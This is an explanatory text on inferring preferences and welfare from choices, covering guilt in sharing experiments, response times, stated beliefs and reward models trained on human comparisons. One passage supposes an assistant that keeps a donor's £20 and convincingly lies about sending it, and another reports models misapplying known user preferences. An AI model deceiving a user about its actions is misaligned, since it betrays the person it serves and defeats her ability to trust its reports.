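Suppose the woman's choices show that she would give up £1 to avoid one point of guilt on a ten-point scale. If she rates her guilt about avoiding the collector at 2 points, k is 2. We can then add £2 to the £3 she would pay to avoid him and conclude that being asked is as bad for her as losing £5.

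### An experiment on sharing money

Bernheim and colleagues tried this method in an online experiment with 2,740 people. In seven dictator games, each participant chose between a fairer split and a more selfish one. The fairer split gave her $2 and her partner between $0.50 and $2, while the selfish one gave her between $2.50 and $4 and her partner nothing. In another part of the experiment, a computer assigned her the same splits, usually with no mention of an alternative.

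Participants rated both the options they chose and those they turned down for guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction. People were 13 percentage points less likely to choose an option with the highest guilt rating than one with the lowest, when the other ratings were the same. Unfairness and financial satisfaction also helped predict choices after the researchers accounted for happiness and overall satisfaction, so those two broad ratings didn't capture everything people cared about. Correcting for noise in the ratings didn't change this result.

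The researchers measured the value of each outcome in dollars by comparing it with a payment that the computer assigned to the participant alone, so $4 from the computer was worth $4 by definition. When a participant chose $4 for herself and nothing for her partner, that outcome was worth only $2.68 to her on average if the partner could have had 50 cents, and $2.31 if the partner could have had $2.

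On average, a selfish split was worth $1.03 more to participants when the computer assigned it than when they chose it themselves. Guilt could explain this difference. Fairer splits were also worth more when the computer assigned them, by 37 cents, although participants felt prouder when they chose them.

Choosing reduced the value of selfish splits more than that of fair ones, so people's choices exaggerated how much they would benefit if someone else imposed a fairer split. An analyst relying on those choices would overstate the share of people better off with an imposed fair split by 7% to just over 15%, depending on the game.

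Some of the difference came from knowing about the alternative. When the computer showed participants what else it could have assigned, they valued a fairer split about as much as when they chose it themselves. But they still valued a selfish split 76 cents more when the computer assigned it than when they chose it.

These results are compatible with the finding that people pay to choose their own lottery, because the lotteries affected only the participant's earnings and she had no partner to feel guilty about. Some participants may still have paid because delegating felt like shirking, and might have been content if someone had decided for them without asking. So the amount a person pays to keep a decision doesn't show how she would feel if she had never had it.

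### Paying to avoid the choice

In another part of the experiment, participants could take between $3 and $5 to skip a dictator game without their partner finding out about the game. If these choices measured welfare, the payment people would accept to skip a game would match the value of playing it when they couldn't skip it. The two were close in one of the three games, at $3.82 and $3.88. In the other two, the choices implied values about 90 cents too low ($4.11 instead of $5.01, and $3.87 instead of $4.77).

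Skipping the game felt worse than getting the same payment from the computer (the guilt k in the collector example), which made people less willing to skip. But being able to skip also made playing less attractive, by between 40 cents and $1.01, which made people more willing to skip.

If having a way out reduces the value of giving to the collector by c, the woman will pay up to 5 − k + c to avoid him. In two of the three games, this reduction was larger than the effect of guilt about avoidance, so people's choices made the request to share look worse for them than it was. An analyst therefore can't assume that guilt is the only source of error, or that a payment to avoid a request understates how bad the request is for the person.

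### What the ratings have to capture

The method assumes that ratings mean the same thing whether or not people choose. Bernheim and colleagues found some support for this. They estimated weights from the games that people could skip, and those weights accurately predicted choices in the ordinary dictator games. But they couldn't run the same test for splits that the computer assigned, because people made no choices there.

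The ratings may also omit a feeling. If it is stronger for one option than another, it may help explain people's choices, so the researchers might notice it. If making a decision is equally unpleasant whichever option people pick, the unpleasantness will cancel out, just as W(X) did. The ratings of happiness and overall satisfaction should capture part of it, but choices can't show whether they capture all of it.

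A more serious limitation for an assistant is the assumption that people ultimately care only about their own mental states. Under this assumption, a donor can be altruistic, because learning that a family has food can make her happy, but she can't care whether the family really gets the food if she will never find out. An assistant that kept the £20 and convincingly lied about sending it would then do as much for her as one that sent it. Most donors would disagree, so the assistant should also record what happened to the money.

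### Bigger decisions

The experiment involved only a few dollars, so in March 2025 Bernheim and colleagues ran three surveys about larger decisions, each with between 468 and 496 usable responses. In one, they asked about raising the early-withdrawal penalty on retirement savings from 10% to 30%, to help people control their spending. Of the respondents, 44.0% said the higher penalty would make them better off if they chose it, but only 19.3% said so if the government imposed it. So although participants in the sharing experiment did better when the computer decided, we can't conclude that people are generally better off without choices.

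Another survey asked why people don't spend more time planning. About 80% of respondents thought their finances would improve if they did. Among those who thought more planning would help, whether with their finances, health or careers, between 45% and 49% gave reasons such as anxiety or feeling overwhelmed, and between 28% and 39% said they lacked time. Thinking about setting aside time for planning caused similar but usually weaker feelings. An assistant that asks someone whether she wants help with her finances may therefore cause some of the anxiety that its help is meant to prevent.

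In the third survey, which was again about doorstep fundraising, people expected to feel guiltier if they chose not to open the door than if they were out and saw the fundraiser on a doorbell camera. Among those who seemed inclined to give, the difference was more than 30% of the guilt scale. These answers cast doubt on DellaVigna and colleagues' estimate of what social pressure costs households, because the estimate assumes that avoiding a fundraiser feels the same as never meeting one. However, all three surveys asked how people expected to feel in imagined situations, which may differ from how they would really feel.

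### Does choosing change what people want later?

Choosing might change later preferences, so an observer who asks someone to choose could alter the preference he is trying to measure. Psychologists call this the mere-choice effect when the choice gives the person no new information. In typical experiments, researchers trick people into believing they chose an object, and people then rate it more highly.

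A different design is used to test whether preferences change after real choices, but it can suggest a change that didn't happen. Suppose someone gives two paintings the same rating, chooses one, and then rates it higher than before. She may have liked it slightly more all along, and her second rating may only report that preference more accurately.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, avoided both problems. They gave each participant eight choices between a target lottery and another lottery that was obviously better or worse. They randomly made the other lotteries better, so that the participant would reject the targets, or worse, so that the participant would choose them. These choices revealed only that people prefer more money. Each participant then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither obviously better nor worse.

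If choosing something makes people like it more, those who had chosen the targets should have picked them more often in the second stage. They picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. A separate group that had never seen the targets before picked them 6.06 times. The main comparison included 586 people, after the researchers excluded anyone who had ever picked an obviously worse lottery.

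This is good evidence that choosing between lotteries has no large effect on how people value them a few minutes later. It is less relevant to the woman's choice between £20 for the food bank and £24 for a shelter, because that choice involves a real trade-off. She may persuade herself afterwards that the charity she picked was better. Alós-Ferrer and Granic didn't test choices of this kind, and say that doing so properly would need a new experimental design. The woman may also learn something by giving, for example that she enjoys hearing from the shelter. That would be a reason to update an estimate of her preferences, but wouldn't show that the act of choosing had changed them.

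### Are choices all that matter?

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, argue that economics needs only data on choices. In their view, saying that someone prefers x to y means that she would choose x over y, so economics doesn't study differences in welfare that affect no choice. They do accept that psychology can inspire economic models, as Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) explains.

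There is a good case for this view because the reluctant giver and the willing giver make the same choices, so an economist can predict donations without knowing which is which. Econlib (2006) also endorses the point that findings about one subject can't contradict claims about another, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. A measurement of guilt therefore can't refute a theory that is only about choices.

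Relying on people's choices also protects them from anyone who claims to know their feelings better than they do. If we accept that welfare can differ in ways no choice can reveal, an official or an AI system could justify almost any decision by appealing to such differences.

Economists often want to say which policies make people better off. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that such claims usually assume an outcome is worth the same whichever menu it came from. Choices can't confirm this assumption, so the usual approach already depends on a view about people's minds. *How mindless is standard economics really?* similarly argues that standard economics has content that no choice procedure can reveal. Economists can avoid this objection by defining "welfare" as only what people choose, but then saying that a policy raises welfare no longer implies that anyone feels better.

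The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue that science can legitimately study mental states. They give the example of children who are learning to speak and make grammatical mistakes in patterns that trial and error wouldn't produce. Linguists explain these patterns by what happens in children's minds, although their evidence comes from what children say. Guilt could similarly help explain why people give when asked but avoid collectors. The argument is weaker for a feeling that affects no choice, since that feeling can't help explain choices. Evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as people's own reports.

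Gul and Pesendorfer's approach is enough for a system that only predicts behaviour, but a system meant to benefit people needs more. Its developers could decide that benefiting someone means giving her what she would choose, but that is a moral judgement, and it would lead the system to give away the reluctant giver's money. If they follow Dietrich and List, they can treat her unobserved guilt as a fact to investigate, but they still have to decide how much it should count against her other wishes.

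While the woman is in hospital, the assistant could message her each week to ask whether to send the £20. If she is a reluctant giver, she will say yes every time and wish it hadn't asked. Asking whether it should stop could also make her feel guilty. The assistant could instead compare how she said she felt in earlier weeks when nobody happened to ask her for money with how she said she felt in weeks when somebody did. If she was clearly happier in the weeks without requests and didn't give unprompted, the assistant has some reason to keep the money in her account and not message her.

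## Choose extra data: reports, beliefs and response times

The assistant learned something from the woman's reports of how she felt in different weeks that it could not have learned from her choices. Many theories of choice predict the same ordinary choices, as the economist Caplin notes, so economists design new kinds of data. Each kind helps resolve particular ambiguities but relies on its own assumption, and an analyst should know beforehand what would show that assumption to be false.

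### Asking people what they expect

A teenager who leaves school at 16 may expect that staying on would add little to her pay, or she may not care much about pay. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that researchers usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming what people expect, and that they should ask people instead. He recommends asking for probabilities, because expected utility theory requires numbers and "likely" could mean 60% or 90%.

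Consider again the proposer who had £10 to divide and offered £4 instead of £2. If she thinks a £2 offer has a probability q of acceptance, and β is the weight she puts on being ahead, she prefers to offer £4 when

6 − 2β ≥ q(8 − 6β)

If she says that q is 90%, β must be at least 0.35, so she isn't selfish. If she says 70%, any β from zero upwards fits, so she may or may not be selfish. If the analyst doesn't ask and assumes that she knows the true acceptance rate, which is 80%, he will conclude that β is at least 0.14 in both cases. He will then credit a proposer who believes q is 70% with a concern for equality that she may not have.

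Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population Using Experimental Decisions*, collected such beliefs from a representative sample of the Dutch population. In their ultimatum game, 377 proposers divided €10 and then estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each possible split. Their average estimates were far from the actual acceptance rates, so it would have been a mistake to assume that the proposers' beliefs were correct.

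A model that used the stated beliefs predicted choices much better than one that assumed correct beliefs. Its estimates also predicted very closely what a separate group gave in a dictator game. This is a good test because recipients in that game can't reject an offer. If fear of rejection had inflated the model's estimates of generosity, it would have predicted too much giving.

Proposers who were optimistic that their offers would be accepted also tended to be less bothered by having less than the other person. An analyst who assumes that beliefs and preferences are independent will therefore attribute some of the effect of preferences to beliefs.

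The method assumes that people state the beliefs they acted on. Bellemare and colleagues asked about beliefs after the decisions so that the questions couldn't influence the offers, but a proposer might then give an estimate that justifies her offer. They also asked some proposers how many people would accept and others how many would reject. If the two sets of answers don't add up to about 100, the wording is affecting them. Many answers of exactly 50% are another warning sign, because people often give that answer when they don't know.

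### Why close decisions take longer

People usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. In the drift-diffusion model, this happens because a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the balance reaches a threshold on one side. The balance drifts quickly towards an option she strongly prefers, but if her preference is weak, noise pushes it back and forth for longer. People therefore tend to spend the most time on the decisions that matter least, because discovering that one is indifferent takes longer than recognising a clear preference.

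The pattern also appears in decisions about other people. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) found that response times were longest where its model predicted indifference.

Response times help with an ambiguity in the logit model. The woman gave the money herself 75% of the time, which fitted either a mild preference with little noise or a stronger one with more noise. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, point out that the drift-diffusion model becomes the logit model if we ignore the times. If we don't ignore them, we can use the relationship

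average time = (threshold / drift) × (P(A) − P(B))

The drift measures how strongly she prefers A, and the threshold measures how much evidence she needs before deciding. If the noise in the evidence is set to 1, a drift of 0.275 and a threshold of 2 mean that she chooses A 75% of the time and takes 3.6 seconds on average. With a drift of 0.55 and a threshold of 1, she chooses A just as often but takes 0.9 seconds on average. We can therefore use her response times to distinguish a mild preference that she considers carefully from a stronger one that she acts on hastily. The noise level is still a normalisation, so the times don't show whether she cares more than somebody else does.

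Echenique and colleagues applied their method to an experiment in which people chose between earlier and later payments. For each person, they fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted another 40, with an average error rate of 6%. Using response times improved the predictions. It also raised the estimated discount factors, so an analyst with only the choices would have judged people to be less patient.

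### Revealing a preference without assuming the shape of the noise

The logit model assumes a particular shape for the noise in people's choices. Without such an assumption, we can't tell which option a person prefers on average. Suppose that on 60% of days, the woman values giving the money herself by 1 more than letting the assistant give it, and on the other 40% she values letting the assistant give it by 2 more. If she chooses the option she values more each day, she will usually give the money herself, even though on average she values letting the assistant give it more, by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2.

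*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can solve this problem. Let A(t) be the share of all decisions in which a person chooses A within t seconds, and let B(t) be the same for B. If A(t) is at least as large as B(t) for every t, she values A at least as much as B on average, whatever the distribution of the noise.

The proof uses the fact that a quick choice indicates a large difference in utility on that occasion. Call this difference D, counted as positive when it favours A. If choices of A are at least as common as choices of B up to every time limit, then differences of any given size or more favour A at least as often as B. The average of D is

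∫₀^∞ [ P(D > v) − P(D < −v) ] dv

and the term in brackets is never negative, so the average isn't either.

In the woman's case, the larger differences favour the assistant, so she should decide faster on the days she chooses the assistant. Suppose she takes two seconds on those days and four on the others. Within three seconds, she has chosen the assistant in 40% of all decisions and herself in none, so the condition fails and the analyst knows not to rely on the 60%.

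Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example in which assuming symmetric noise leads to the wrong answer. A person whose taste for risk varies chooses between a certain £1 and a 1-in-20 chance of £20. She takes the £1 in 60% of her choices, but the gamble has the higher average utility because she values it far more than the £1 when she is most willing to take risks.

The theorem assumes that stronger preferences produce faster choices and that this relationship is the same for both options. If accepting the assistant's offer takes one tap and declining takes four, the comparison is biased. *Time is Knowledge* suggests checking whether the condition still holds under a range of adjustments for such differences. Symmetric noise, which the logit model assumes, always produces data that satisfy the condition. If the data violate it, either the noise isn't symmetric or response times don't reflect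 strength of preference in the assumed way.

In data on repeated snack choices, this test identified a preference in slightly more than 60% of the noisy choices. The analyst needs another assumption to identify preferences in the rest.

If the analyst assumes symmetric noise, response times can also rank two options a person has never compared. Suppose the woman usually picks the food bank over a shelter after some hesitation, and usually picks it over a museum at once. This implies that she prefers the food bank only slightly to the shelter but strongly to the museum. She therefore prefers the shelter to the museum, which her choices alone would not show.

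The right measure of hesitation here is the time by which she has picked the food bank in half of all trials, not her average time. This is because, under symmetric noise, the utility difference is above its average in half of all trials. If she picks the food bank over the shelter in 80% of trials, the right measure is the 62.5th percentile of her response times for those picks, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%.

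Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, report that this method correctly predicted 81% of new choices between snacks. They then tested it on two sets of choices between gambles, where it correctly predicted 76% and 72%. The standard methods they tested, which assume particular formulas for utility and noise, correctly predicted at most 60% and 59%. The advantage disappeared when they used a version of the method that also assumes the noise has the same distribution for every pair of options. The method requires people to face the same choice several times, which limits its use with records of everyday choices.

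### Defaults, difficulty and speed

The October 2026 version of *Time is Knowledge* uses response times to estimate what people would choose without a default. About 600 people said whether they would be vaccinated against COVID-19. Some saw a form with an appointment already made, others saw one with no appointment, and the rest saw no default. The method assumes that the two defaults distort an indifferent person's choice equally, so that she accepts either one equally fast. It can then estimate how many people prefer to be vaccinated and how many prefer not to be.

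| | Share remaining unvaccinated |
|---|---|
| Default is no appointment | 34.2% |
| Default is an appointment | 30.3% |
| No default | 33.5% |
| Prediction from response times | 33.8% |
| Prediction from averaging the two defaults | 32.3% |
| Prediction from Goldin and Reck's method | 31.5% |

The prediction from response times is very close, but each group had only about 200 people, so an error of three percentage points would have been unsurprising. When the researchers redrew the two default groups at random 5,000 times, response times gave the best prediction in 57% of the samples. That is more often than either of the other two methods, but less impressive than the single result suggests.

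Response times also depend on things other than strength of preference. Some people are slow at everything, which an analyst can partly correct for by comparing each person's time with her time on a simple question. Some choices are also easier than others. Anyone would quickly choose a trip to Paris plus a dollar over the same trip without the dollar, but this doesn't mean that she cares much about a dollar.

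People may also decide in different ways. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) treats the time people spent on a sharing decision, which ranged from 3 to 168 seconds, as a sign of how much thought they gave it. A quick generous choice would then suggest intuition, but it could equally come from a strong preference for giving. Varying the cost of the gift would help to separate these explanations. If response times reflect closeness to indifference, they should be longest near the cost at which the person stops giving.

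People seem to use response times to infer each other's preferences. Scimex's *We can guess the choices of others* describes an experiment led by Sophie Bavard in which participants with little other information could often guess people's social preferences from how fast those people decided.

### Imagined choices and predicted happiness

The assistant has never seen the woman choose between a transfer and no gift, but before she goes into hospital, it could describe the situation and ask whether she would want the money sent. Questions like this can cover choices that people haven't faced, and the answers help if people would do what they say.

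People's real choices often differ from the ones they say they would make. Economists call this hypothetical bias. Commonly, people say they would pay more for something than they actually do. The woman may say "send it" because the answer has no consequences for her and sounds generous. The assistant can check by telling her that it will carry out one of her answers, picked at random. If her answers change, the earlier ones were a poor guide to what she would really choose.

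Another option is to ask which outcome would make her happier. In 2012, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones gave people dilemmas, such as a choice between a well-paid job and one that left more time for sleep, and asked which option they would choose and which would make them happier. The two answers agreed about 83% of the time. The disagreements followed patterns, and people's predictions about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices even after accounting for predicted happiness.

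An assistant that aimed only at predicted happiness would therefore go against people's stated choices about one time in six. It might, for example, take decisions away from someone who wanted to control her own life. But both answers were about imagined situations, so some of the disagreements may arise because people mispredicted what they would choose or how they would feel.

People also use rating scales differently. One person's 7 out of 10 may describe the same feeling as another's 5, and a person may change how she uses the scale. Bernheim and colleagues' combined measure, which weights several ratings by their effect on choices, also relies on people using the scales consistently.

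*Time is Knowledge* discusses a survey of 3,743 people in which the share who called themselves "rather happy" rose with income, but by less at higher incomes. Extra money may add less happiness for richer people, or it may keep making them happier without changing their answers, because "rather happy" is the highest answer available.

Here too, response times can help, if people answer faster when their feelings are further from the dividing line. The researchers clearly rejected the hypothesis that each extra dollar adds more happiness as income rises, but couldn't reject the hypothesis that it adds less. Their test assumes that happiness affects response speed in the same way at every income. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times similarly to measure bias in survey answers and to show when a standard analysis may be inadequate.

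### Watching the same people several times

A population's total behaviour may not show how many people of each kind it contains. If half of a food bank's supporters give in a particular week, half may always give and the other half never give, or each supporter may give every other week. One week's total can't distinguish these cases, but records of the same people over several weeks can.

*Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) shows that three occasions can be enough to recover the mix of types and how often each type chooses each option. Two occasions are not enough. For example, if there are two types and each person either gives or doesn't, the unknowns are the share of one type and each type's probability of giving on each occasion. With two occasions there are five unknowns, but the records provide only three independent numbers. With three occasions there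 are seven of each.

The table shows two mixes that fit the same two weeks of records. For simplicity, each person's probability of giving stays the same from week to week.

| Mix of supporters | Give in one week | Give in both of two weeks | Give in all of three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% give with probability 0.90, 40% with probability 0.20 | 62.0% | 50.2% | 44.1% |
| 50% give with probability 0.963, 50% with probability 0.277 | 62.0% | 50.2% | 45.7% |

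The types must behave differently enough. With three occasions and two types, it is sufficient that on each occasion the analyst can match each type to a different option which that type sometimes chooses. The result then holds for almost all possible probabilities, with exceptions such as two types that behave identically.

The method also assumes that nobody changes type, and that one person's choices are independent once we know her type. Habit would violate independence, because giving last week would make her more likely to give this week. A fourth week of data can reveal such a violation, though three weeks are enough for identification. The estimates from three weeks predict how often people will give in all four, and a bad prediction means an assumption is wrong.

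The result also doesn't show what the types are. An analyst who finds a group that gives 90% of the time still has to find out whether its members are altruists or give for the warm glow of giving. Knowing what a type would never choose can help identify it. For example, a vegan won't order steak.

### Combining different kinds of feedback

One person may give an assistant several kinds of feedback. The woman demonstrates what she wants by giving money herself, compares two charities when asked, and corrects the assistant by cancelling a transfer. In 2020, Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed treating all three as choices driven by one reward function. A demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done, a comparison is a choice between two options, and a correction is a choice between stepping in and letting the assistant continue.

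To use this approach, the designer has to specify, for each kind of feedback, which options the person was choosing from, what each option implies about the outcomes she wants, and how noisy her choices are. A logit formula then gives the probability of the feedback under any reward function. Multiplying these probabilities combines the evidence, provided the noise is independent across pieces of feedback.

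One reward function has to explain all the feedback, so misreading one kind affects the conclusions from all of it. Suppose that in nine out of ten comparisons, the woman says she would rather the assistant sent the food bank £20 than the food bank got nothing. With a noise scale of 1, this implies that she values the transfer log(9/1) = 2.20 more than no gift. She also cancels eight of the assistant's ten transfers because she wants to give the money herself. If the designer assumes that her only alternative was no gift, the cancellations imply a value of log(2/8) = −1.39 for the same difference.

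Pooling the two sources gives 11 choices out of 20 in favour of the transfer, and a value of log(11/9) = 0.20. On this estimate, she barely cares whether the food bank gets the money and will favour the transfer in only 55% of future comparisons, although she has been favouring it in 90%. Collecting more feedback in the same proportions would make the assistant more confident in the wrong value.

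The designer can catch this error by fitting each source separately before combining them. Values as far apart as 2.20 and −1.39 are unlikely to come from the same reward function, so at least one reading is probably wrong. If the designer adds "give it herself" to the options assumed for each cancellation, the conflict disappears. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence that the readings are right, since both can share the same mistake.

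### Ranking possible experiments

An assistant can't run every test, and each one takes some of the woman's time. Payró and Piermont (2024), in *Modeling the Modeler*, propose three principles for choosing between experiments:

- Two experiments that could lead to the same conclusions are equally valuable, however different they look.
- The value of a conclusion doesn't depend on what the experiment would have shown if the person had chosen differently.
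- An experiment that always narrows the candidates further is at least as good.

They prove that, given a standard assumption about how the analyst ranks random mixtures of experiments, anyone who follows these principles ranks experiments by

value = Σ μ(W) τ(W)

Here W is the set of candidate preferences that remain after a particular result, μ(W) is the probability of that result, and τ(W) is how much the analyst values narrowing the candidates to W. The sum covers all possible results.

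The analyst chooses τ to suit the purpose. One choice is −log μ(W), which rewards any reduction in uncertainty. Another equals 1 if the result answers a particular question and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the woman refuses the assistant's offers for exactly one of four equally likely reasons: doubt about delivery, habit, warm glow or a wish to impress her neighbour. While she is in hospital, the assistant should send the money if her reason is doubt or habit, and keep it if her reason is warm glow or impressing her neighbour. The table compares three tests, with uncertainty measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

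| Test | Reasons that would lead her to let the transfer go ahead | Average reduction in uncertainty | Chance of settling the hospital question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee delivery | Doubt | 0.81 bits | 25% |
| Guarantee delivery and tell her neighbour about the gift | Doubt, neighbour | 1 bit | 0% |
| Guarantee delivery and send the money unless she objects | Doubt, habit | 1 bit | 100% |

The last two tests reduce uncertainty equally, but only the last shows what the assistant should do. The simple guarantee reduces uncertainty less than telling the neighbour does, but it is more likely to show what the assistant should do.

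The ranking depends on the list of candidates and their probabilities. If the woman wants to decide for herself, a motive that isn't on the list, she will object in the last test and the assistant will attribute her objection to warm glow or her neighbour. The formula also leaves out how much a test burdens her, so the assistant has to weigh that separately.

Before adding a kind of data to the list of possible tests, an analyst can check what it would contribute:

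| Data | Ambiguity it can remove | What the analyst must assume | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | Whether a choice reflects expectations or preferences | People report the beliefs they acted on | Answers change with the wording, or many are exactly 50% |
| Response times | Which option a person prefers on average when her choices vary | Stronger preferences produce faster choices, equally for both options | Times follow the difficulty of the question or the number of taps |
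| Imagined choices | How she ranks options she has never faced | She would do what she says | Answers change when one of them will count |
| Happiness ratings | How outcomes feel when she doesn't choose them | She uses the scale consistently, and the rating covers what she cares about | Other aims predict her choices after accounting for happiness |
| Repeated choices | Whether people differ or each person varies | Types stay fixed, and choices are independent within a type | Estimates from three occasions mispredict a fourth |
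| Mixed feedback | Whatever one source leaves open and another doesn't | The designer has the right options, meaning and noise for each source | Sources fitted separately give conflicting values |

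## Check what AI training data reveal about preferences

An assistant that serves one woman can choose its next test, but developers of language models usually have to work with existing comparisons, in which someone read two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. Many of the ambiguities in the woman's choices also affect these data.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which is logit choice between two options with the noise scale set to 1:

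P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores r to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, A's score ends up 1.10 above B's. The developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt identify only the differences between their scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that we can add any number to the scores of all the answers to one prompt, and a different number for another prompt, without changing any predicted pick. So if an answer to a question about charities scores 3 and an answer to a question about tax scores 1, the first wasn't necessarily more useful.

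Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This method also identifies only the differences between rewards within each situation, not their absolute levels. In Rawat's example, the rewards it implies are 0.76 too low in one situation and 0.10 too high in another, although every difference within each situation is correct.

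The data also identify differences only for the kinds of answers that raters compared. Suppose every answer in the data gives advice about donating. The reward model will still score an answer in which the assistant makes the donation itself, but that score depends on how the network generalises, because raters never compared answers of that kind.

### Who chose the comparisons

Chatbot users often write their own prompts and then rate the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat learning from such ratings as a problem of causal inference, because developers want to know what a person would have picked if she had seen something else. Three assumptions are enough to identify this:

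- Consistency: the recorded pick is the one the person would make whenever she saw that prompt and those answers.
- Unconfoundedness: nothing unrecorded affects both what a person sees and which answer she prefers.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers had some chance of appearing.

Unconfoundedness can fail when people write their own prompts. In one of the paper's examples, medical experts ask about more specialised topics than other users and prefer answers that are more technical. Suppose 80% of experts and 20% of other users prefer a technical answer whatever the question. Experts ask 90% of the questions about rare diseases and 10% of those about colds. Technical answers win 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons about rare diseases, but 26% of those about colds. A reward model trained on these data would favour a technical answer for a patient who has just learned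 that she has a rare disease, although most people like her would prefer a plain one. If the developers had assigned questions to users at random, they would have seen that the topic did not affect which answer people preferred.

Positivity can't hold literally, since there are far too many possible texts for all of them to appear in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that answers affect people through a limited number of features, such as accuracy and tone, and require every combination of features to appear. But some combinations are rare. For example, complete answers are seldom short, so a person who keeps picking complete answers may just like long ones.

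They tested the effect of such correlations with simulated raters, who gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and following instructions three quarters. When the two features were unrelated in the training data, the reward model correctly predicted 64.5% of the raters' picks in a test where the features were negatively correlated. When their correlation in training was 0.9, it predicted only 57.8%. Accuracy on new examples that resembled the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset from which they drew the answers. Unlimited data would still separate imperfectly correlated features, so this experiment shows a shortage of informative data, not a failure of identification.

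A second experiment examined people's goals. In a widely used dataset, some raters wrote ordinary requests and judged the answers on helpfulness, while others wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and judged the answers on harmlessness, so their goals affected both their prompts and their ratings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used artificial labels for how each group would have rated the other's prompts, and gave the reward models each rater's goal as an input. When goals and prompts always matched in training, all three model designs tested correctly predicted fewer than 55% of choices in mismatched cases, such as a rater who cares about helpfulness judging answers to a harmful request.

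Adding mismatched cases to the training data helped all three designs. The best design discouraged the network from using clues about the type of prompt, but even it failed when the training data contained no mismatched cases. Real datasets are harder to work with because developers seldom know what each rater was trying to achieve. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons and deliberately varying the features of answers.

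### Values and styles that always go together

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models infer when a value and a style are perfectly correlated in a user's choices. For example, a user always chooses a formal AI agent that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice. The model must then predict whether the user will choose an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

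The researchers combined 11 values with 20 contrasts in style or manner, in fields such as healthcare and finance. In each prompt, they showed a model 5, 20 or 40 of a user's choices and asked it for one prediction. On average, the nine models predicted the option with the user's apparent value only 30% of the time, and no model exceeded 40%. Telling the models to follow the value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

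The number of examples made almost no difference, as expected when both explanations predict all the user's choices. The 30% therefore measures the models' default when the data fit both explanations equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, since some people do choose on style. But a model that usually defaults to style will often be wrong about people who choose on value. A few choices between one option with the preferred value and another with the preferred style would be better evidence than any number of choices where the same option has both.

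The benchmark presented the choices in a prompt, so the result may not hold for a model trained on such choices. All nine models also date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

*PairPref* (2026) tested whether eight models could tell when a user's known preference should affect an answer and when it shouldn't. When writing their own answers, the models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. In one case, a user who liked pour-over coffee needed advice in a place that had only urn coffee, and the model recommended waiting and going to another shop. An assistant with this tendency might learn that a woman likes to give donations by hand and then hold them back while she is in hospital, without considering whether the preference still applies.

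A developer can also have the model state its guess about a person's preferences in words. A person can correct a sentence such as "you prefer formal answers" more easily than millions of network weights. *From Weights to Words* (2026) found that language models usually give sensible explanations when asked to explain a choice. It also used verbal labels to improve preference learning in experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people in each.

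### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer answer B by 4 units, and that these units are comparable between people, which their choices can't establish. Among 100 people, choosing A gives the first group 60 × 1 = 60 units, while choosing B gives the second group 40 × 4 = 160, so B is better in total. But if everyone reliably picks their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons and scores log(60/40) = 0.41 higher than B.

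Raters' mistakes can reverse this. With logit errors and a noise scale of 1, the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second group 2% of the time. A then wins 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 45% of comparisons, so B scores higher. With a noise scale of 0.5, A wins 53% and scores higher again. So the answer developers train the model to give can depend on how carefully the raters read, even if nobody's preferences change.

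The other answers in the dataset matter too. Suppose A is a short answer, B is a longer one, and C is B with padding. Of the raters, 60% prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. If raters always pick their favourite and see each pair equally often, the answers win these shares of comparisons:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
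| B (long) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (padded) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although most people prefer A to both B and C. Without C, which everyone likes less than B, A would have scored highest.

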